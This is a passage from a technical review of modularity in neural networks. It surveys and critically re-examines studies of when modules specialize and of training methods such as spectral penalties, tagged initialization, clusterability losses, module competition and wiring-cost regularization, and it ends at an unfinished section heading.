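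Separate outputs reduced specialization compared with a shared readout. In that setup, one group often made all the decisions while the other supplied context, which lowers the score. For example, if the deciding group has normalized scores of 0.9 on both digits, and the other has 0.9 on its own digit and 0 on the other, $F$ is only 0.45, although the groups have quite different roles. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is arguably a form of specialization that their measures miss.

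Specialization also changed while the network was running. With constant images and many connections, it dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate, then stayed level. With noisy images, which provide new information at each step, it kept falling. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both groups came to represent it. Once both were visible, each group favored its own digit, but this difference then faded. A group could therefore measure as specialized at one time step and unspecialized two steps later, with the same wiring.

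### When modules specialize in theory

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of shared inputs mathematically in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*. They worked out how modules learn when their neurons are linear, meaning that each neuron outputs the sum of its inputs unchanged. Each object in their data has features, such as size, shape and color, and a unique index. Some outputs depend only on the features. A network can compute these outputs from the features, which also works for new objects, or from the index, which amounts to memorizing each object.

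Three features with two values each give eight objects. To learn the feature rule alone, a network needs three examples whose feature patterns are linearly independent. Three random objects meet this condition 57% of the time, and four random objects include three that meet it 91% of the time. To learn from the index, a network needs all eight objects as examples.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that a dense linear network trained by gradient descent never learns the pure feature rule in these datasets. The features and the index vary together across the training examples, so the network learns to use both. With three features and one index signal of strength 1, their equations imply that eight ninths of each feature output comes from the features and one ninth from the index. Giving the feature outputs their own module doesn't prevent this if the module still receives the index. The module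 learns the pure rule only if both its inputs and its outputs exclude everything specific to individual objects.

They also trained convolutional networks on images of three digits side by side, to label each digit and to classify the whole number as one of 1,000 classes. In a single network, learning the whole-number labels interfered with learning the digits. Using two parallel sets of layers, one for each kind of label, largely removed this interference, and digit labeling generalized well to new images. Both sets saw the entire image, so separating the outputs alone can be useful in practice even where the linear theory rules out perfect specialization.

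Béna and Goodman's small groups specialized even though they received both digits, because they lacked the capacity to recognize both. The linear theory does not cover this case, because its modules always have enough capacity to learn everything they receive.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a different theory that makes "separable" data more precise. The theory covers when a network uses less energy if each neuron represents one variable instead of a mixture. The neurons can't have negative activations, and the network must preserve all the variables while keeping activations and weights small. Take two uncorrelated variables that average 0 and range from −1 to 1. A neuron that represents their sum needs a bias large enough to keep its activation from going negative. If both variables can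 be −1 at once, the bias must be 2, which uses $2^2 = 4$ units of energy. Two separate neurons each need a bias of 1, so together they use only 2 units. But if the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1, and mixing uses less energy.

In this theory, mixing therefore depends mainly on whether extreme values can occur together, and less on how often they do. In experiments with nonlinear networks, removing extreme combinations from the data caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left those combinations possible. This seems to conflict with the covariance result for the two-digit networks, because all pairs of digits remain possible until the digits are perfectly correlated. However, Dorrell and colleagues studied single neurons under an energy penalty, while Béna and Goodman measured what a readout can learn from a whole group. A readout trained on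 correlated pairs can predict the second digit from the first, which lowers $F$ even if the group receives nothing from its partner.

Starting weights matter too. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analyzed two linear neurons that have the same connections and can learn the same mapping. A neuron's learning speed depends on

$$k = \sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}, \qquad \lambda = h^2 - \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

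where $s$ is the strength of the relationship to be learned, $h$ is the neuron's outgoing weight and $w$ is its list of incoming weights. Training leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. With $s = 1$, $k$ is 2 for a balanced neuron and about 3.6 for one with $\lambda = 3$. If the faster neuron finishes before the slower one gets going, it does the whole job. Networks with identical wiring, and so the same Q, can therefore end up with different degrees of specialization.

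### Separate activity without separate wiring

Groups can specialize without extreme separation in the wiring. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, left all the connections of a recurrent network in place and penalized the mutual information between two preset halves. The tasks were to remember two independent bits and to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals.

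A second network estimates the mutual information. It receives the activations of both halves and learns a function $T$ that gives high values to pairs from the same moment and low values to shuffled pairs. The estimate is

$$\hat I = \langle T \rangle_{\text{real pairs}} - \log \langle e^{T} \rangle_{\text{shuffled pairs}}.$$

If the halves are independent, real and shuffled pairs look the same and the estimate $\hat I$ is near zero. The main network trains to reduce its task error, an L2 penalty and $\hat I$ together, while the second network keeps improving that estimate.

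Tomoda and colleagues then computed Q in two ways for the same two halves. Functional Q uses the absolute correlations between neurons' activations, and structural Q uses the absolute recurrent weights. The last column shows the share of weight inside the halves, calculated from structural Q by assuming both halves have the same total weight.

| Task | Functional Q | Structural Q | Weight inside halves |
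|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit memory | 0.299 | 0.114 | 61% |
| Chaotic signals | 0.375 | 0.088 | 59% |
| Chaotic signals, no L2 penalty | 0.380 | 0.013 | 51% |

The two kinds of Q measure different quantities, so the gap between them doesn't show how much more modular the activity is. Functional Q is also close to what the penalty directly rewards. The outputs give better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the halves' preference for different memory bits averaged 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it. For the chaotic signals without L2 regularization, the preference was still 0.46, even though the wiring was almost evenly mixed. Groups can therefore specialize at a structural Q far below the levels that Béna and Goodman found necessary, if training directly rewards specialization.

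Once the halves specialize, L2 regularization probably helps separate the wiring by shrinking connections between them that are no longer useful. For the chaotic signals, though, structural Q covers only one of three recurrent weight matrices. The other two belong to the network's gates and could be more or less separate than the one measured.

The penalty didn't always produce two working modules. In 10 of the 20 memory runs, structural Q stayed below 0.1. In the failed run that the paper examines in detail, one half was nearly idle and the other stored both bits. This keeps the penalty low, because noise in the idle half carries no information about the working half.

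On the memory task, functional Q rose within the first 300 training steps, while structural Q grew more gradually. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that functional specialization comes first and probably drives the change in wiring. The memory result covers only the ten runs that developed separate wiring, but the same order appeared across all 20 runs on the chaotic signals. This order may still be specific to their method, since the penalty acts on activations and affects the weights only through them.

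### From fifty neurons to large networks

The averaged copies of a digit classifier already showed that separate wiring doesn't guarantee distinct functions. Béna and Goodman's result is stronger evidence of this, because their task gave each group its own input and an obvious sub-task. But it can't show how often separately wired groups in large networks lack distinct functions, or how high Q must be before we can safely infer distinct functions from the wiring.

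The thresholds themselves don't carry over. For $g$ equal groups with the same density $p$ between every pair,

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+(g-1)p} - \frac{1}{g}.$$

With $p = 0.11$, two groups keep 90% of their connections inside and have a Q of 0.40, while twelve groups have a similar Q of 0.37 but keep only 45% inside. With only two groups, density and the share of connections inside always change together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. The first version notes that the parity task may also make the threshold unusually extreme, because the groups need to exchange only one bit.

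In the most clusterable pruned perceptrons among the image classifiers, about 70% of a typical cluster's edge weight leaves the cluster, compared with 10% of a group's connections in the two-group network at $p = 0.11$. Hod and colleagues found that removing clusters from image classifiers usually did more damage than removing random groups, although the two-group results would suggest that such clusters hardly specialize. The findings are compatible because the clustering algorithm drew its boundaries after training and could follow any specialization that had formed, whereas Béna and Goodman drew theirs before training. They point out that looking only at their two groups could miss specialized sets of neurons that cross the boundary.

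Networks without preset groups provide some support for their conclusion about scarce resources. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained perceptrons with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five arithmetic tasks at once. They removed weights one at a time and scored how concentrated each weight's influence was on particular tasks. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median score was 0.28 without regularization and 0.88 with strong L1 regularization, while the first block remained much less specialized. Keeping only the weights important for one task preserved most of the accuracy on that task and reduced it on the others. A very small transformer showed a similar pattern.

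These tasks had separate outputs by design, so a division was already built into the network for the deepest weights. Shi and colleagues leave open whether the same would happen if nobody had specified the tasks.

Modules in larger networks can also specialize when they compete. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes modules that competed for images from ImageNet-100. When only one module handled each input, the modules specialized strongly by meaning, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Because competition was part of the training, this doesn't show that separate wiring alone would have been enough to make them specialize.

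## Training networks to have separable weights

Competition between modules is one of several ways to change training so that a standard, fully connected network separates into groups. Other methods penalize weights that are hard to partition, or start from weights that already favor some groups. They usually improve the clusterability score but modestly reduce accuracy. It is much less clear that the groups perform different functions.

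### Penalizing small eigenvalues

The Cheeger inequalities imply that a graph whose $k$-th Laplacian eigenvalue is small enough can be split into $k$ parts that are only weakly connected to each other. Filan and colleagues therefore added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of $L_{\text{norm}}$ to the training loss, each multiplied by 0.1. Each training step computes the eigenvalues of the current weight graph, adjusts the weights to reduce the combined loss, and then resets each hidden neuron's scale with the $\sqrt{2}$ rule.

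This works because an eigenvalue has a derivative with respect to every weight. If $u$ is the eigenvector for $\lambda$, scaled so that $\sum_i d_i u_i^2 = 1$, then

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial A_{ij}} = (u_i-u_j)^2 - \lambda\,(u_i^2+u_j^2).$$

In the six-neuron network with weights of 3 and 1, the second eigenvalue is 0.5, and the entries of its eigenvector are $+1/\sqrt{32}$ for the neurons numbered 1 and $-1/\sqrt{32}$ for those numbered 2. The derivative of the eigenvalue with respect to an edge's weight is −1/32 for an edge inside a group and 3/32 for an edge between groups. Training therefore shrinks the weights between groups three times as fast as it enlarges the weights inside them.

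The derivation printed in the paper gives a different result because it misses half of each weight's effect on the degrees. Two neurons connected only to each other have eigenvalues of 0 and 2 whatever the weight between them, so the derivatives should be zero, but the printed formula gives nonzero values. Training with that formula would add a general push toward larger weights. The reported n-cuts don't depend on the formula, since they come from clustering the finished networks.

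In *Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks*, which extends their 2020 conference paper, Tam and Dunson (2023) penalize only the second eigenvalue, and for a different reason. They want to stop neurons from becoming too dependent on one another, which can cause overfitting. Their Laplacian is not normalized, so shrinking all the weights also lowers the penalty. To save computation, they replace the eigenvalue with an upper bound, $\sum_{ij} |W_{ij}|(z_i-z_j)^2$, where $z$ approximates the corresponding eigenvector. This is an L1 penalty that is strongest for connections between neurons with very different values of $z$.

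Filan and colleagues thought the exact eigenvalues would take too much computation for their usual perceptrons, so they used networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They trained ten networks per condition. In a footnote, they attribute most of the computation to a coding problem they noticed too late.

| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruned | n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Below all shuffles | Test accuracy |
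|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut by 1.60, but it also lowered the average for shuffled versions of those networks by 1.12. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from the sizes of the weights, not their arrangement. With pruning, the penalty raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%, so Filan and colleagues' claim that the method has little effect on accuracy is true only without pruning.

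Without pruning, the penalized networks were more clusterable than the unpenalized ones but, on average, less clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. The penalty apparently made the weights more uneven without putting the large ones in separate groups, much as L1 regularization does. The penalty also doesn't match the measurement, because it covers the eigenvalues relevant to four clusters, while the n-cut in the table uses 12.

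### Tagging neurons before training

The second method of Filan and colleagues changes only the starting weights:

1. Initialize the network as usual.
2. Give every hidden neuron one of $c$ tags at random.
3. Multiply each weight between neurons with different tags by $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each weight between neurons with the same tag by $1+(1-\beta)(c-1)$.
5. Train as usual.

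For perceptrons, $c$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 0.6, so weights between neurons with the same tag are multiplied by 4.6 and the others by 0.6. About a tenth of the connections between hidden layers join neurons with the same tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1), but same-tag connections now make up 46% of the total weight.

| Network and data | Pruned | Ordinary start | Tagged start | Shuffles of tagged networks |
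|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | no | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | yes | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | no | 10.69 | 10.53 | 10.66 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | yes | 10.46 | 10.15 | 10.00 |

All 20 tagged perceptrons had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. In the pruned MNIST networks, 48% of a typical cluster's edge weight left the cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffles, and test accuracy was 98.3%, almost the same as with ordinary initialization. Tagging had a far larger effect than the eigenvalue penalty and took much less computation.

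Pruning probably helps so much because weights between neurons with different tags start out at about an eighth of the size of the others. Pruning keeps a tenth of all connections, which happens to be the share that joins neurons with the same tag. If training didn't change these sizes much, pruning would remove mostly connections between neurons with different tags.

The method had little effect on convolutional networks. The small unpruned ones all had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, but only by about one percentage point of a typical cluster's edge weight. None of the pruned ones passed the test, and neither did any VGG. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Filan and colleagues used a milder $\beta$ of 0.8 for these networks, which initially puts only 28% of the weight on connections within a tag.

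Since the tags are random, the groups exist before the network has seen an image. Any distinct functions they have at the end must have developed during training. This would make these networks good subjects for lesion tests, but Filan and colleagues measured only the wiring and the accuracy.

### Rewarding weight inside fixed blocks

A more direct approach is to choose the groups and reward the network for keeping its weight inside them. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, did this with what they called an enmeshment loss. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, revised the measure and renamed it clusterability. For one weight matrix $W$, it is

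$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same module}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2},$$

and training minimizes the usual loss minus $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. (The papers print the sign inconsistently, but the aim is always to raise $C$.) The 2024 formula used the weights without squaring them, so positive and negative weights could cancel.

In the 2024 experiments, a network trained for one pass through the data, then spectral clustering divided a layer into modules, and training continued for ten more passes with the new loss. The 2025 paper found that clustering first brought no lasting benefit. It instead divides each layer into equal blocks of consecutive neurons, usually four, and applies the loss from the start. This loses nothing in an untrained network, where the order of the neurons is arbitrary, but in a pretrained model the blocks may split existing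 groups of neurons.

Because $C$ squares the weights, it makes a split look better than the n-cut would. In either layer of the six-neuron network, the split by number keeps 75% of the absolute weight inside the groups, but $C$ is 18/20, or 0.9. A few large weights can also dominate $C$. In a layer of 64 by 64 weights in four blocks, where one weight inside a block is 30 and all the others are 0.1, $C$ is 0.97, although 70% of the absolute weight runs between blocks. Reporting the n-cut beside $C$ would expose such cases.

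Golechha and colleagues also used $C$ to argue that ordinary trained networks form highly enmeshed clusters. With two clusters, a layer of an image classifier scored about 0.6, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance for clusters of equal size. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.24 with four clusters, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The published algorithm runs k-means separately on a layer's input neurons and output neurons. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, and the algorithm never matches the two sets of numbers. In the six-neuron network, one numbering gives a $C$ of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Without matching, even a perfectly separable layer would score $1/k$ on average. Unequal clusters can instead raise the score. If two clusters held 72% and 28% of the neurons, weights with no structure would score about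 0.6. The conclusion is still plausible, because the n-cuts of ordinary perceptrons also support it.

Training on $C$ raises it easily. The 2024 image classifiers reached a $C$ of 0.99 and performed about as well as before. Two passes of fine-tuning raised Pythia-70m's $C$ from 0.24 to 0.97 with four blocks, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. In GPT-2 small, another language model, the first weight matrix of each layer's perceptron could usually reach a higher $C$ than the second before performance dropped.

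The clearest result comes from modular addition, in which a one-layer transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network solved the task completely with almost no weight between blocks in any component. Earlier work had shown that ordinary transformers solve it by representing the numbers as sine and cosine waves, and the separated network's inputs had nearly the same wave patterns. Golechha and colleagues infer that it had learned the same algorithm despite its very different wiring.

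### From disjoint circuits to smaller ones

The first 2025 version reported that separated networks "learn different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". Its main evidence that the blocks had distinct functions came from two lesion tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier. One test switched off every block but one, to see which classes that block could recognize alone, and the other switched off only that block. By both tests, one block was responsible for trucks and another for deer.

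These tests lacked a comparison with an ordinary network cut into the same number of blocks. Any block is likely to matter more for some classes than others, so the results couldn't show that the loss had caused the specialization. In the July 2025 revision, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the stronger claim. They reported smaller circuits but no more task specialization than in ordinary networks, and said the modules didn't bring the expected interpretability benefits. When they trained Gemma, a larger language model, on chemistry questions in different categories, its blocks did not specialize by category and its performance got worse.

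The GPT-2 results are hard to use because the revision contains two opposite interpretations of the same chart. According to the main text, typically only one or two of the four blocks in the separated model could make a given prediction alone, while in the ordinary model three or four could. An appendix describes the numbers as counts of blocks that *fail* alone, which would mean the separated model's blocks are more interchangeable than the ordinary model's. In a further test, no single block was enough for 80% of the separated model's predictions.

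The remaining benefit is smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues removed connections from a CIFAR-10 classifier one by one, keeping only those it needed to recognize a given class. The resulting circuits were on average 61% larger in the ordinary network than in the separated one. For MNIST, the percentages printed in the 2024 paper average about 38%.

The revision argues that this can't be a direct result of weakening connections between blocks, since there are only 1,024 such connections among 271,424 parameters. But in a 64 by 64 layer split into four blocks, 1,024 is the number of connections inside the blocks, and there are 3,072 between them. In the 2024 charts, each circuit is roughly 1% of the network or less, which is at most about 2,700 parameters. The weakened connections therefore outnumber those in a whole circuit, and removing them could explain much of the saving. Counting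 how many of the saved connections ran between blocks would show whether it does.

Golechha and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect that a layer split into separate blocks is easier to analyze. A layer of 64 ReLU neurons has up to $2^{64}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, whereas four separate blocks of 16 have $4 \times 2^{16}$, or about 262,000, if one counts each block by itself. But the four blocks operate at the same time, so their combinations multiply. The smaller count applies only if one can understand each block without knowing what the others are doing.

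The blocks in the image classifiers specialize little even at a $C$ of 0.97 or more, although the groups in Béna and Goodman's networks specialized at comparable levels of separation. Each of those groups received its own digit. In the image classifiers, every block can use the whole image through the earlier layers and contributes to the same ten outputs, so separating the blocks in the middle of the network creates no particular pressure to divide the classes among them.

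### Making modules compete for images

Other researchers have trained networks to have modules with specific functions, often so that engineers can reuse or replace part of a network. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) added losses that strengthen the ties within modules and weaken those between them. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) used class labels to determine what each module does, training neurons to respond similarly to images of the same class and differently to images of other classes. Its modules had up to 24 times fewer weights than those from earlier methods.

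Rossigneux and Haroun's method, introduced in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, gives the modules no labels. For a layer with $K$ modules, it handles each image as follows:

1. Measure each module's energy, the square root of the sum of its squared activations.
2. Turn the energies into probabilities $q$ with a softmax, so that the most active module gets the highest probability.
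3. Keep only that module and set the other activations in the layer to zero.
4. Train on the classification loss plus a routing loss.

For a batch of $B$ images, the routing loss is

$$L_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q(x_i)) - H(\bar q),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over the batch. The first term is low when each image clearly favors one module, and the second prevents the same module from winning every time. With four modules, the loss is 0 if all images go to one module or if every image is equally likely to go to any of them. It reaches its minimum of −1.39 when every choice is certain and each module gets a quarter of the images. In the main version, modules also have soft edges and compete for neurons, so one can grow at the expense of the rest.

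Rossigneux and Haroun compared this method with ordinary training and with Golechha and colleagues' clusterability loss on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. They recorded which module was most active for each image and computed the mutual information between that module and the image's class. If each module were always the most active one for a different quarter of the classes, the mutual information would be 1.39.

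| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information, class and module |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 |

The winning module therefore gives a lot of information about the class after training with competition, and almost none otherwise. In Rossigneux and Haroun's experiments, networks trained with the clusterability loss were about as accurate as those trained with competition, and slightly more accurate than ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-100. These results don't support their description of the loss as reducing accuracy.

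The comparison favors competition because it is based on which module is most active. Competitive training relies on this for every image, while it has no special role in the other networks. A module could matter a lot for certain classes without ever being the most active. Lesions avoid part of this problem. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that was most often the most active for its images. They then removed one module at a time and compared the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on that module's classes with the drop on all other classes.

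| Training | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clusterability loss | second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competition | second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability loss | third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competition | third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

The ordinary network also has a gap, and in the second layer it is nearly as large as the gap with competition. Any division of a layer should produce a gap, since a block that is very active for some class will usually matter for that class. Only the excess over the ordinary network's gap is therefore evidence for a training method. Competition clearly increased the gap in the third layer but hardly at all in the second, where mutual information had differed 18-fold.

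The clusterability loss does surprisingly well, with the largest gap in the second layer, but its modules divided the classes very unevenly. In the third layer, 86 of the 100 classes belonged to one module, while with competition each module had between 23 and 28. All the lesion figures come from a single trained network per method, so small differences between them mean little.

Modules trained by competition can also function without each other, at least within a layer. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a control network with the same routing loss but all modules active. Its activity was still organized by class, but it performed poorly when they kept only the winning module. Networks trained with one module active per layer instead performed worse with all modules active. With competition in two layers, accuracy was 59.4% with only the winners active and 36.2% with all modules active.

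### When the score becomes the target

A score that training has optimized can still describe the wiring. If little weight runs between two blocks, an analyst has fewer connections to follow, whether the data or a penalty removed the rest. But the score is then only weak evidence about the task. Unusually low n-cuts in an ordinary network may mean that the task divides into parts, whereas the penalty is enough to explain them in a penalized network.

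Comparison with shuffled copies showed that the unpruned networks with the eigenvalue penalty had low n-cuts because their weights were uneven. But this comparison can't distinguish groups that the task produced from groups that the experimenter chose. The tagged perceptrons scored much better than their shuffled copies even though their groups were drawn at random. A better control would be to train the same network, with the same penalty or tags, on random labels. Any separation that appeared there would not come from natural parts of the task.

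Competition has a milder version of the problem. Its routing loss rewards information between images and modules, while the reported score measures information between classes and modules. Dividing the images by brightness would satisfy the routing loss just as well, so the match with classes is a real finding. However, training contributed much to the score by making the choice of module informative about the image.

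The safest arrangement is to train on one quantity and judge by another. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* comes close to this. Its networks learn four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output, and the Laplacian eigenvalues serve only to count the clusters afterward. The activity-dependent noise, with exponent $\alpha$, adds an expected error of

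$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ji}^2\,|h_i|^{\alpha}$$

to a network with one hidden layer, where $h_i$ is the activity of hidden neuron $i$, $W_{ji}$ is its weight to output $j$ and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Training can use this expression as a penalty in place of the noise. When $\alpha$ is 0, it is ordinary L2 regularization, which doesn't make mixing the four functions any more expensive than keeping them apart. When $\alpha$ is 2, it has the further advantage that rescaling a neuron leaves it unchanged.

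Four clusters appeared, one for each function, even though the penalty has no term for groups. The eigenvalues are informative here because training didn't directly reward them and the correct answer was known in advance. But stronger noise increased errors as well as making the clusters clearer, and the number of training examples needed to find the modules grew exponentially with the number of independent parts.

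## Networks limited to few or short connections

Training can also penalize connections without specifying any groups. Some neuroscientists have long suspected that pressure to limit connections makes brains modular. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested this idea by evolving small neural networks on a computer.

### Evolution with a cost on connections

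Each network received an eight-pixel image with a left and a right half. Certain patterns in each half counted as an object, and the network had to output whether both halves contained one. Over 25,000 generations, fitter networks left more offspring, which were randomly mutated copies. In one condition, fitness depended only on accuracy. In the other, selection also favored a low sum of squared connection lengths, although this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

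With the cost, the best networks had a Q of 0.42, compared with 0.18 without it. They were also slightly more accurate. The best two-way split put the left and right inputs in different groups in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. Clune and colleagues call this functional modularity, but it describes only the wiring. Individual neurons provide better evidence about function. In 39% of runs with the cost and in none without it, one neuron's output exactly matched the correct answer for the left half and another's matched the correct answer for the right half.

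Networks with perfect accuracy exist at both high and low Q, so selecting for accuracy alone creates no pressure toward modules. However, the accurate networks with the smallest penalty for connection length are modular. Penalizing the number of connections instead gave similar results, so the effect doesn't require a penalty on length. Q was still 0.35 when the inputs were in random positions.

Part of the rise in Q probably comes from having fewer connections, whatever the task. Among randomly generated networks, those with fewer or shorter connections tended to have higher Q regardless of their performance. Penalizing connections also raised Q on a task with no natural parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on. Comparing each evolved network with random networks with the same number of connections would show how much of the increase is due to the task.

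The modular networks adapted faster when the task changed. After a switch from "both halves" to "either half", networks evolved with the connection cost typically needed 3 generations to solve the new task, compared with 65 for those evolved without it. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also led to modules nested inside larger modules.

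### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted the idea to ordinary training by gradient descent. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, places the neurons of each layer in a row and stacks the rows. It then minimizes

$$\ell = \ell^{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}| + y_*\sum_{i,j}|b_{ij}|\Big), \qquad d_{ijk} = A\,|x_{i-1,j}-x_{i,k}| + y_*.$$

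Here $\ell^{\text{pred}}$ is the usual error, $w_{ijk}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in one layer to neuron $k$ in the next, $b_{ij}$ is a bias, $x$ is a neuron's position in its row, and $y_*$ is the distance between rows. $A$ sets how much sideways distance adds to the penalty, and $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty. When $A$ is 0, all connections are penalized at the same rate, which is ordinary L1 regularization.

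Gradient descent can get stuck with large weights between distant neurons. So about every 200 steps, the method takes the neurons with the most total weight and swaps each with another neuron in its layer if that lowers the penalty. These swaps don't change the network's function.

In the six-neuron network with weights of 3 and 1, suppose the neurons numbered 1 are in one column and those numbered 2 are in another. If the columns are 1 apart and $y_*$ is 0.1, the weight penalty is 5.6 before multiplying by $\lambda$. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ trade places, the heavy connections cross between columns and the penalty is 13.6. Swapping the two neurons back returns it to 5.6.

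In one of the tasks, a network learned two unrelated formulas from four inputs:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1+x_3)^3.$$

The trained network split into two parallel parts, one using only $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other only $x_1$ and $x_3$. Its error was 0.0074, compared with 0.0058 for ordinary training. On two other sets of formulas, the error rose by factors of about 8 and 11 but stayed small. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

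Visible modules do not always have separate sub-tasks. A network that learned addition modulo 59 formed three tree-shaped modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module probably supplies part of the evidence for every answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but if each module could find the answer alone, the other two would still get it right after one was removed.

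### How much of the modularity comes from the layout

Liu and colleagues judge modularity by looking at drawings of the network, whose appearance depends on where the neurons are placed. The six-neuron network looks like two neat columns in one arrangement and a tangle in the other, but its n-cut is 0.5 in both. A network trained with L1 regularization alone could therefore contain the same groups as one trained with the full method and merely look disorganized. Applying the swaps to the trained L1 network before drawing it, or computing the n-cut of both networks, would make the comparison fair.

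The distance penalty changes the network's weights as well as how the network looks when drawn. On a task with the outputs $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$, networks trained with the penalty could have more of their weights pruned at a given error than networks trained with L1 regularization alone. Adding swaps brought no clear further benefit in this test.

Short connections can produce a high Q even without distinct groups. Suppose 100 neurons form a ring and each connects only to its two nearest neighbors. If we divide the ring into ten blocks of ten, 90% of the connections fall inside blocks, compared with 10% expected by chance, so Q is 0.8. Moving every boundary by five neurons gives the same Q, so the choice of groups is arbitrary.

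In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether the method makes circuits easier to find automatically. To find a circuit that detects circles in handwritten digits, Nainani ran a network on a 3 and copied in activations from a run on an 8, one neuron at a time, then kept the neurons in each layer that brought the output closest to the output for the 8. A second search used 9s and 4s to look for a circuit that detects straight lines. In the table, "mismatch" is the remaining difference in outputs, so lower is better, and "kept" is the share of connections in the circuit.

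| Training | Circles: mismatch | Circles: kept | Lines: mismatch | Lines: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 13.7% | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| L1 only | 2.34 | 4.5% | 1.38 | 4.4% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 3.7% | 1.69 | 4.2% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.8% | 1.47 | 1.9% |
| Full method | 1.27 | 1.4% | 1.33 | 1.6% |

L1 regularization accounts for most of the improvement in mismatch. For lines, the full method and L1 alone are too close to tell apart, given confidence intervals of about ±0.3. The distance penalty accounts for most of the further drop in connections, but as Nainani notes, networks that are already sparse yield sparser circuits. The full method shortened the search by less than 3%. These results are good evidence that the method makes networks sparse, but the experiments didn't measure whether it makes them modular.

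### Recurrent networks with cortical geometry

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* reports Q for networks with a distance penalty. The researchers used the positions, connections and recorded activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex to build recurrent networks of 312 neurons. They trained eleven versions on three decision tasks. The full version takes its starting weights from correlations in the mouse's neural activity. It penalizes each weight in proportion to the distance between the two neurons it connects and to their communicability, a measure of how easily signals can travel between them along all paths.

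Three versions reached a Q of about 0.4 to 0.5, while other versions that lacked the cortical starting weights, the spatial layout or both stayed near 0.1. All three used the real positions and the communicability penalty, but they had different starting weights. One started from the cortical weights in their original arrangement, another from the same weights shuffled, and the third from random weights. The positions and the penalty together therefore seem to matter more for Q than the activity data.

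High Q and good performance did not always go together. The version with random starting weights was only 63% accurate on the first task, about the same as a plain recurrent network. A version with a different communicability penalty reached 98.5% accuracy with much weaker modularity. Short connections may also have contributed to the high Q values, since they can raise Q without creating natural groups, as in the ring.

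### Transformers with most weights at zero

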